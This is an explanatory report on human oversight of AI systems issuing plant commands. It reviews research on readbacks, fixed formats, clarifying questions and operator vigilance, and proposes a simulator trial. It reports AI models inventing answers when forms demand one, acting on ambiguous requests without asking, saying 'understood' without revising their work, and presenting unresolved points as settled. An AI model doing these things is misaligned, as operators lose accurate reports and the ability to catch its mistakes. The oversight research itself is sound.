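In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) used a model that works directly from sound. It had a word error rate of 16.7%, or about one wrong, missing or added word for every six spoken. It identified the speaker as a pilot or a controller correctly 96.6% of the time. In a separate test on written transcripts, it extracted every callsign, command and value correctly in only 21 of 56 samples. Some of the errors were trivial, such as "one four knots" where the answer key had "at one four knots".

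Chung's system caught a pilot who read back flight level 130 when the controller had said 110. Chung describes only one other readback, which was correct, and reports no detection rate. In an earlier study that Chung cites, people judged readbacks with 95.6% accuracy and an automated system with 59.9%. SCOPE's 91% can't be compared directly with that system's 59.9%, because the two studies used different recordings and labels.

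False alarms could be a bigger problem in real traffic than in these tests, because real readbacks are usually correct. Suppose 1% of readbacks are wrong, and a system detects 91% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. In 1,000 readbacks, it will raise about 9 true alarms and 50 false ones.

### Recognising codewords

Ships' emergency calls begin with a codeword that shows how serious the situation is: MAYDAY for distress, PAN-PAN for urgency and SECURITE for a safety warning. In *SeaAlert*, Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) tested whether software could sort radio messages into these three classes and a fourth for routine calls. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,872 messages, some without codewords. They then turned the messages into speech, added radio noise and transcribed the result.

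| Method | Accuracy on clean text | F1 on clean text | F1 with heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for codewords only | 57.3% | 0.585 | Not reported |
| A statistical model based on word counts | 68.0% | 0.674 | 0.423 |
| RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 | 67.6% | 0.670 | 0.595 |

Both trained models relied heavily on codewords and did much better on messages that contained one. Heavy noise removed 27% of the codewords from the transcripts. RoBERTa handled the noise better, presumably because it could use more of the surrounding text.

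Both trained models also misclassified all three messages about drills. Three messages are too few to estimate an error rate, and a current language model would probably do better. But this mistake is typical of software that has learned a codeword's usual meaning and doesn't check whether the speaker is using it that way. A plant that reserves "execute" for real orders needs another way to give those orders in training.

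The figures may slightly understate the models' accuracy, because the correct answers came from the instructions that Atia and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini. One message labelled a safety warning describes a ship adrift without steering, which a coastguard might well consider urgent.

### A perfect readback of a misunderstood order

When SCOPE detects a faulty readback, it also writes the correct one by copying the controller's instruction and moving the callsign to the end. Deng and colleagues report that SCOPE corrected 96.63% of faulty readbacks this way and attribute the rest to faults it did not detect. Apart from finding the callsign, this method requires no understanding of the instruction.

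An AI system could read back the order "close Foxtrot two five after pump Bravo has stopped" word for word and then send a command to close the valve immediately. A verbatim readback is therefore even weaker evidence of understanding from a machine than from a person.

Suppose operators speak 1,000 orders to an AI system, which mishears 20 and misinterprets another 10 that it heard correctly. If the system reads each order back verbatim, the 20 misheard orders produce wrong readbacks, and operators catch 80% of those. They catch none of the 10 misinterpreted orders, because those readbacks are correct.

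Now suppose that the readback also states the effect of the order, and that this lets operators catch 60% of the misinterpretations.

| Form of readback | Misheard orders left | Misinterpreted orders left | Total left | Oversight reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0% |
| Verbatim | 4 | 10 | 14 | 53% |
| Verbatim, plus the effect | 4 | 4 | 8 | 73% |

For instance, an operator might say, "Close Foxtrot two five once Bravo's down." A verbatim readback would repeat the ambiguous "down". A readback that also stated the effect would add, "The valve will start closing when Bravo's motor switches off, while the pump is still turning." An operator who wanted the pump to stop first would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

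The 60% is a guess, and an experiment would have to measure it. It might be too high, since operators can overlook a stated effect just as they overlook a wrong valve number. If stating the effect exposes 60% of the misinterpretations but operators catch only 80% of those, about 9 errors remain instead of 8. The extra sentence could also distract operators from the valve number, particularly if they already confirm readbacks out of habit. But even if operators caught only half of the misheard orders, the longer readback would leave 14 errors, the same as the verbatim one.

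If operators type their orders, the system can't mishear them, and a verbatim readback catches none of the 10 remaining errors. Oversight reliability falls from 53% to zero, although fewer errors get through. Better speech recognition would have a similar effect. After repeated perfect readbacks, operators might conclude that the system understood them, even though the readbacks could no longer reveal its remaining mistakes.

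The stated effect has to come from the command the system is about to send. If the language model explains the order in its own words, it could describe the right effect and still send the wrong command. An ordinary program could instead read the command waiting at the gate and use the plant's drawings to work out which equipment would lose its water supply. Some effects, such as how fast a tank will heat up, may be too complicated for such a program. The AI system could predict those, but it should tell the operator that they are predictions.

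### Whether fixed formats make models reason worse

A gate that accepts only fixed messages forces the AI system to write in a fixed format. This could make the system worse at working out what an order means. Most experiments on this use JSON, a notation programs use to exchange labelled data.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science and logic problems, with answers either in ordinary text or in one of four formats. All six open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worse on average when they had to use a format, by about 1 to 7 percentage points. Of the four commercial models, only the oldest, GPT-5 nano, did worse on average.

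Those results are for prompts that only asked for the format. Software can also enforce a format by blocking any text that would break it. Lee and colleagues found that asking for the format caused most of the loss in open-weight models and enforcement added little. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports roughly the opposite for three other open-weight tests. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 1 point for Qwen3-8B. A plant therefore can't assume that enforcement is harmless for its own model.

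*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found a much larger loss on hard maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Lee and colleagues found no loss in Haiku 4.5. The results probably differ because Fan's form was long. It asked for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and Haiku often reached the length limit before finishing it.

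Stronger models can be affected too. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer of 133 competition problems in JSON, although a difference that small could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini had the worst result. Its score fell from 60% to 10% when Fan made it answer only by filling in a program's inputs, with no space to work out the answer first.

Both teams recovered most of the loss by letting the model reason in ordinary text and then convert its answer to the required format. A gate can easily allow this, because only the final message has to be in controlled language. None of these experiments used operational orders, and "request, close, Foxtrot two five" is far shorter than Fan's form. The format is most likely to matter when the system must first work out something difficult, such as whether closing the valve would starve a running pump.

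### Room to say "I do not know"

A fixed format can do more harm when it has no place for the true answer. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models how people had reacted to invented social media posts. The models could see how many likes and replies each post had, but not what the replies said, so they could not know the reaction. Usman asked for the answer in prose, in a form with an option for insufficient evidence, and in a form where the model had to choose a reaction. The table shows how often the models made up a reaction.

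| Model | Prose | Form with the option | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

When GPT-5.5 had no evidence, it almost always said so in prose, but it always invented an answer when the form required one. If a plant's form allowed only "running" or "stopped" for pump Bravo, a model like this might well pick one after the sensor failed. Usman tested six models with the form that required an answer, and telling them not to guess made no difference to four of them.

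Haiku got 0% in the last column because it ignored the form and explained in prose why it couldn't answer. Opus did the same in most trials. A gate would reject such a reply and alert the operator, which is much safer than accepting an invented reading.

The option to decline solved the problem for GPT-5.5, but most of the open-weight models ignored it. Five still ignored the option on the questions that mattered, even when software enforced the form and made the option available. These results give only limited support to open dialogue, because most of the models also invented reactions in prose.

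A space for free text may help more than another option on the list. In a second test, Usman gave the models customer support records without a transcript of the call. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials when it had to choose from a list, but each time it wrote in the space for a customer quotation that none was available.

Usman worked alone and used invented material, and a crowd's mood is very different from the state of a pump. The results didn't even carry over from one of Usman's tests to the other, since Sonnet nearly always made up the crowd's reaction but never made up anything about the customer.

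Other experiments also suggest that an option to decline affects models differently. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions and told eleven models that they could answer "none".

The eleven still chose a wrong answer between 12% and 97.5% of the time. In a related test in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every set of questions but still answered between 17% and 54% of the unanswerable ones. It is newer than the models in the air traffic tests. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that adding "I don't know" to medical questions affected 17 models inconsistently. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tested models on images and video, suggests that short lists of answers such as yes and no encourage guessing, because a guess seems to carry little risk.

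A plant that uses fixed messages should therefore include "cannot determine", followed by a short reason in free text, and check that its own model uses it. Engineers could disconnect a pump's sensor in a simulator, ask the system about that pump, and count how often it guesses. They should mix in questions it can answer, since a system that always declines would otherwise pass. They would also need many questions, because even if the system makes no guesses in 100 independent trials, its true rate of guessing could be as high as 3%.

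## Whether AI systems reveal misunderstandings in open dialogue

An AI system that is free to say anything does not always say when it is unsure. In Usman's test, most models made up an answer even when they could write freely. For a question to prevent a mistake, the system has to notice that an order is ambiguous, ask about it and act correctly on the answer. If a system notices 80% of ambiguous orders, asks about 80% of those and acts correctly on 80% of the answers, its questions resolve only about 51% of ambiguous orders (0.8³). The operator has to stay alert enough to catch any mistakes in the rest.

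### Noticing an ambiguity

People don't set a high standard for asking about ambiguous wording. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 conversations from a building game in Minecraft, in which one player could see the target structure and told another where to put blocks. In 16 places, a player used words that could refer to more than one thing in the game, such as "the red end" of a structure. The human players asked about none of them. The researchers then gave four language models each conversation up to the ambiguous words. Depending on the model and the prompt, the models asked a relevant question in none to five of the 16 cases.

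The comparison favours the models, because their prompt required them to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, and nobody had told the people to do this. The people did ask questions, but about other things. The conversations contain 182 clarifying questions, often about a missing colour or direction, and 218 requests for confirmation. Builders often put the blocks down first and then asked, "like that?"

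Guessing and then checking works well in a game where the builder can remove a misplaced block, and it would also suit plant changes that are easy to reverse. Many ambiguities are harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", it rarely matters what "that" means, and a system that asked would be a nuisance. But in one conversation, the architect wanted a block on each side of "the previous one", and the builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. A model instead asked which of two places the architect meant.

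### From noticing to asking

A model may recognise an ambiguity and still not mention it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only for an answer, the models nearly always gave one. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

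The gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones even if it couldn't tell them from clear ones. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old. They asked even less often when they had background passages to read, which is more worrying for plants. An AI system with a plant's drawings and sensor readings might similarly find a plausible response to an order it should have questioned.

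Newer models ask much more often when they have instructions to do so. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on office work with email, calendars and support tickets. The models had instructions to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. In one task, the user wanted the model to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice had sent two with that subject. Across 45 ambiguous tasks, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 20% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 27%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 31% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 62%.

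The rate depended heavily on the situation.

| What the ambiguous request concerned | Acted without asking |
|---|---|
| A largely isolated item | 10.6% |
| An item that people outside the organisation could receive | 16.7% |
| Related items in different programs | 62.2% |
| An item in a series, an email thread or a group of linked tickets | 76.1% |

A process plant resembles the cases in the last two rows, because its equipment is connected and information about it is spread over several systems. However, each row covers only 8 to 13 tasks, and the tasks also differed in other ways. Three outside reviewers checked 13 of the ambiguous tasks and agreed that 10 needed a clarifying question, so some of the models' guesses may have been reasonable.

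A rule requiring confirmation before acting cut unauthorised actions by 52–71% in the three models tested. Their task completion rates also fell by 13–17 percentage points, probably in part because the test had no user to answer them. In a plant, an operator could answer, so the main drawback would be delay.

Asking more questions can also make a system less accurate. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared several strategies on ambiguous questions, with software simulating the user. On one set, the strategy that asked the most questions reduced the average number of wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28. But repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 and irrelevant ones from 0.02 to 0.91, while accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. An operator asked the same question twice during an alarm would probably stop answering carefully.

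The timing of questions matters too, since an order that was clear at first can become ambiguous when a pump trips. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), people building AI agents for a simulated client kept returning with questions, typically more than 20 times per attempt. An AI agent doing the same work tended to ask its questions before it started building. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which ten models asked too few questions and did worse as conversations grew longer.

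### A reactor assistant

Texas A&M University has a test rig that imitates a small nuclear reactor with electric heaters. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4o to the rig's sensors and to a simulation that predicts the rig's behavior. They write that the assistant asked for more information in ambiguous cases instead of making assumptions. They don't say how many such cases there were or how often it asked, and they report no trial with operators.

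The exchange they print is less reassuring. The rig was idle, with its control rod fully inserted and its heaters at about 27°C because nobody had turned the power up yet. The operator gave GPT-4o these readings, along with the simulation's prediction that the heaters would reach about 90°C at a higher power demand, and asked for an analysis of the present state and a forecast. GPT-4o seems to have taken the prediction as a description of how the rig should already have been running. It reported "insufficient heat generation" and wrote that the heaters were "not operating at the required power level".

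An operator who read this quickly might have looked for a fault. Being free to ask questions did not help, because the assistant showed no sign of noticing that it might be confused.

### Puzzles with and without a shared view

Poelitz and colleagues studied how people and an AI system deal with misunderstandings over a longer task. They paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1 to solve puzzles by text. One partner, the helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had 24 pieces, many similar, and had to build the pattern from the helper's instructions. Half the people were helpers and half were workers. In half the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress. Each pair solved a practice puzzle and then four more.

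Pairs with the pictures got significantly more puzzles right, and neither group improved with practice. Earlier studies had found that two people who can't see each other's work compensate by asking more questions and making more corrections. But when GPT-4.1 was the worker in a pair without pictures, it asked fewer clarifying questions and its human partner made fewer corrections, even though their mistakes were harder to see.

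The chat logs show a possible reason for people to give up. In one, GPT-4.1 told a person where to put a piece, and the person asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece. In pairs where the helper had pictures, human workers also asked fewer questions as the puzzles went on. Poelitz and colleagues suspect this happened because the model did not build on the workers' earlier questions.

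Some people moved towards a controlled language without being told to. After GPT-4.1 mentioned the pieces' identification numbers, they began to give orders such as "put ID0 on 0,0". They seemed to do this more without the pictures, though the increase was not statistically significant. Even when people are free to use any words, they may prefer codes if a misunderstanding would be hard to see.

The exact pattern may not hold, because the study had only ten people in each combination of role and view and used a model from 2025. The benefit of the pictures is more likely to carry over to a plant, where a screen could show the operator which valve the AI system has selected. The operator could then catch a mistake that neither side had asked about.

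### Accepting a correction

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, tested what happens after a user clears up an ambiguity. They prepared three versions of each of 290 writing, planning and coding tasks and gave them to two Gemini models. The versions contained the same information, but one stated everything at once, one put the clarification first, and one began with an ambiguous request and clarified it later.

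| Model | Everything at once | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the final answer did what the user wanted. The models scored 7 to 10 percentage points lower when the conversation started with the ambiguous request than when it started with the clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the explicit requirements equally well in both versions (about 74%), so losing track of them does not explain its lower score.

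Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models committing to one interpretation too early. In their example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting and writes something upbeat. When the user explains that the review is about why a product launch failed, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone.

Probability theory shows why early commitment to one meaning is hard to undo. Suppose an operator says that a pump is "down" and later adds a remark that is 20 times as likely if "down" meant stopped as if it meant slowing. A system that had given each meaning a 50% chance should now be 95% sure of "stopped". A system that was already 99% sure of "slowing" should give "stopped" only a 17% chance. If the operator meant "stopped", the second system would still favor the wrong meaning despite updating correctly,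 because it was initially too confident. Lin and colleagues infer such overconfidence from the models' answers rather than measuring it inside the models. They also acknowledge that the order of messages could affect the answers in other ways.

When the ambiguous request came first, the models succeeded in 69% of writing tasks, 38% of planning tasks and 24% of coding tasks. A writer can often fix a memo one sentence at a time, but an early assumption in a program, or in a sequence of valve movements, can affect every part that depends on it.

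An AI system's "understood" is also weak evidence that it has accepted a correction. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged corrections 93.5% of the time but revised their work only 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks, they revised their work more often than they acknowledged corrections.

The researchers then told the models, after the clarification, to discard their earlier assumptions and start again. This raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed all measured traces of the old interpretation. The percentages are consistent with 40 trials in each condition. If so, the gain was only four tasks and could easily be due to chance. In another small test, models that answered directly committed to a wrong interpretation 40% of the time. Models that had to ask first never did, but their answers still contained some traces of it. The traces disappeared only when the models asked first and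 then wrote the whole answer from scratch.

A plant could apply this at the gate between the AI system and the valves. If an operator corrects any part of an order, the gate would delete the waiting command, and the AI system would have to propose a complete new one. The new command could still be based on the old interpretation, so the operator should check the whole order, not just the corrected part.

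When Lin and colleagues had models summarise ambiguous conversations, 62.5% of the summaries presented an unresolved point as settled. An AI system writing a shift handover could likewise turn "Bravo's seal may be leaking" into "Bravo's seal is leaking", and the next shift would have no reason to ask whether the leak had been confirmed.

These results come from two older models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, including its own. Current models may be better at abandoning an interpretation, but a plant should test this before relying on it.

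### Keeping the operator alert

Even a good question from an AI assistant can make the operator less careful. The best estimate of this effect comes from an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which an assistant asked half of 180 people two questions before answering.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
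| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which people named the planted error | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Review time differed by 0.54 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. Acceptance of answers, correct and faulty together, differed by 0.38 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The measure closest to oversight reliability is the share of errors that people named, since they were asking the assistant to fix them. That share fell from 38% to 30%, but a difference this size could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

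People who had answered questions accepted more answers, both correct and faulty. The gap between their acceptance of correct and faulty answers was 24 percentage points, compared with 22 for the others, so they were about as good at telling the two apart. For someone buying earbuds, accepting more answers may be a fair trade for less effort. In a plant, it would be harmful, because wrongly accepting an order can do far more damage than checking a correct one.

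People who had answered the assistant's questions named 23% of the errors in parts of the decision that a question had touched on, and 37% of the errors elsewhere. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock without help. It followed the answer but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the user needed it within a week. Similarly, an AI system could ask which valve an operator means, then close the right valve too early. The operator might not think about the timing after just answering a question about the valve.

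Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should show which points the conversation has settled and which remain open. After the question about the valve, for example, the system could say, "Valve confirmed. Timing not confirmed." They did not test this idea, and operators might learn to ignore these messages as they do other routine ones.

All six scenarios involved consumer decisions, such as choosing a car or arranging a group dinner. Trained operators might be more careful, but they also answer many more questions in a shift, so the effect on them could be larger.

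### Evidence from skilled users

No published trial seems to have tested how an AI system's clarifying questions affect trained plant operators. The closest evidence comes from scientists' work with AI agents. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced and who caught each error in three real experiments. The human detected 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third.

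Other agents caught many errors, sometimes before the human could have, so these figures don't mean that the human missed the other 74–88%. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human often noticed that a result made no scientific sense, particularly from graphs. When the human said that no data had been collected yet, the agent in charge of the team corrected them by pointing to files already on the disk.

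*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines fluent but wrong explanations of what an automated system is doing. Its argument depends on operators believing those explanations, but the researchers did not show them to any operators. They suggest that a test with even ten participants, each trying to pick out the wrong explanations, would be informative. Plants could run that test in an afternoon with recordings of their own AI system.

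### Whether questions expose more than they hide

A rough calculation can combine these results. Suppose an AI system that always guesses would misread 40 of 100 ambiguous orders. A system that can ask questions does so for 61 of the 100, the average rate in the office tasks, and the answers settle the meaning nine times out of ten. To be cautious, suppose also that the operator checks less carefully on every order, not only after a question, so the share of errors caught falls from 38% to 30%.

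| System | Misreadings | Caught by the operator | Get past the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Asks about 61% of ambiguous orders | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Oversight reliability falls, but about half as many errors get past the operator. With these figures, a system only has to ask for clarification on about 13% of ambiguous orders to do better than one that always guesses. All 11 models in the office tasks asked more often than that, but the older models that Su and Cardie tested did not.

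Questions don't help when the system misreads an order without any doubt, as happened at the reactor rig, and a less careful operator will miss more of these misreadings. But if the operator misses an extra 8 of every 100, there would have to be about 150 such misreadings for every 100 ambiguous orders to cancel the gain. Open dialogue with recent models therefore probably exposes more misunderstandings than it hides, provided that they are instructed to ask questions and that they act on the answers.

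This is a better argument for letting AI systems ask questions than for letting them use any wording. A system limited to set phrases could still ask, "Question. Stopped, or slowing?" Free wording should help most with ambiguities that designers did not foresee, but none of these experiments compared free wording with a list of set questions.

### A trial with planted errors

A direct comparison would need trained operators in a plant simulator. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) found that a language model playing the operator answers an AI agent's questions differently than people do, so simulated operators would not be a reliable substitute.

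Each operator would work three sessions, in random order, with the same AI system. In one session, both sides would use controlled language, including a set of fixed questions and objections. In another, they would talk freely. The third would follow the mixed design, with free discussion and orders in controlled language. The screens, the gate and the number of readbacks would be the same in all three, so that only the wording differed. Operators would get equal practice with each form.

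Instead of scripts, the researchers would give operators goals, such as taking pump Bravo out of service without interrupting the cooling water. Because the researchers would know what each operator was trying to achieve, they could tell when the AI system had misunderstood. They would plant six errors of different kinds in each session of about 120 orders.

| Planted error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong referent | The system takes "the suction valve" to be the one on the neighbouring pump |
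| Wrong execution condition | The system takes "down" to mean that the motor has switched off |
| Old interpretation kept | The operator changes the order from Bravo to Alpha, but the system keeps Bravo's pressure limit |
| False belief about the plant | The system relies on an outdated log entry about which pump is running |

The researchers would have to plant the wrong interpretation and let the AI system choose its own words. If they wrote the replies themselves, they would be deciding in advance how much each form of language revealed about the misunderstanding. But a system that they have told how to interpret an order has no uncertainty to express, so they can't use planted errors to test whether it asks for clarification. Each session should therefore also include about ten ambiguous orders with no planted interpretation.

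The planted errors would measure how reliably operators catch mistakes, and the ambiguous orders would show how often the system misreads an order. The main result would be the number of wrong commands per 1,000 orders that the operator failed to catch. Researchers should also count unnecessary questions and correct commands that operators rejected, and record how long each correction took. Half of the planted errors should come during an alarm, since a form that works well on a quiet shift may be too slow in an emergency.

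Suppose operators catch 70% of the planted errors with one form and 80% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 planted errors for each form, or 49 operators with six errors each. Comparing each operator's own sessions would reduce the effect of differences in skill. Recruiting 60 operators would allow for dropouts.

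A simulator may make operators too trusting. Zhang and colleagues describe trainees who rarely questioned the set-ups their instructors had prepared. The researchers should therefore tell operators that the AI system sometimes misreads orders, without saying when. This warning, and an error rate of 5%, would probably make operators more watchful than on a normal shift. The trial could still show which form works better, but operators would catch more errors in it than in daily work. To find out whether they keep checking, researchers could repeat the sessions after the operators have used the system for six months.
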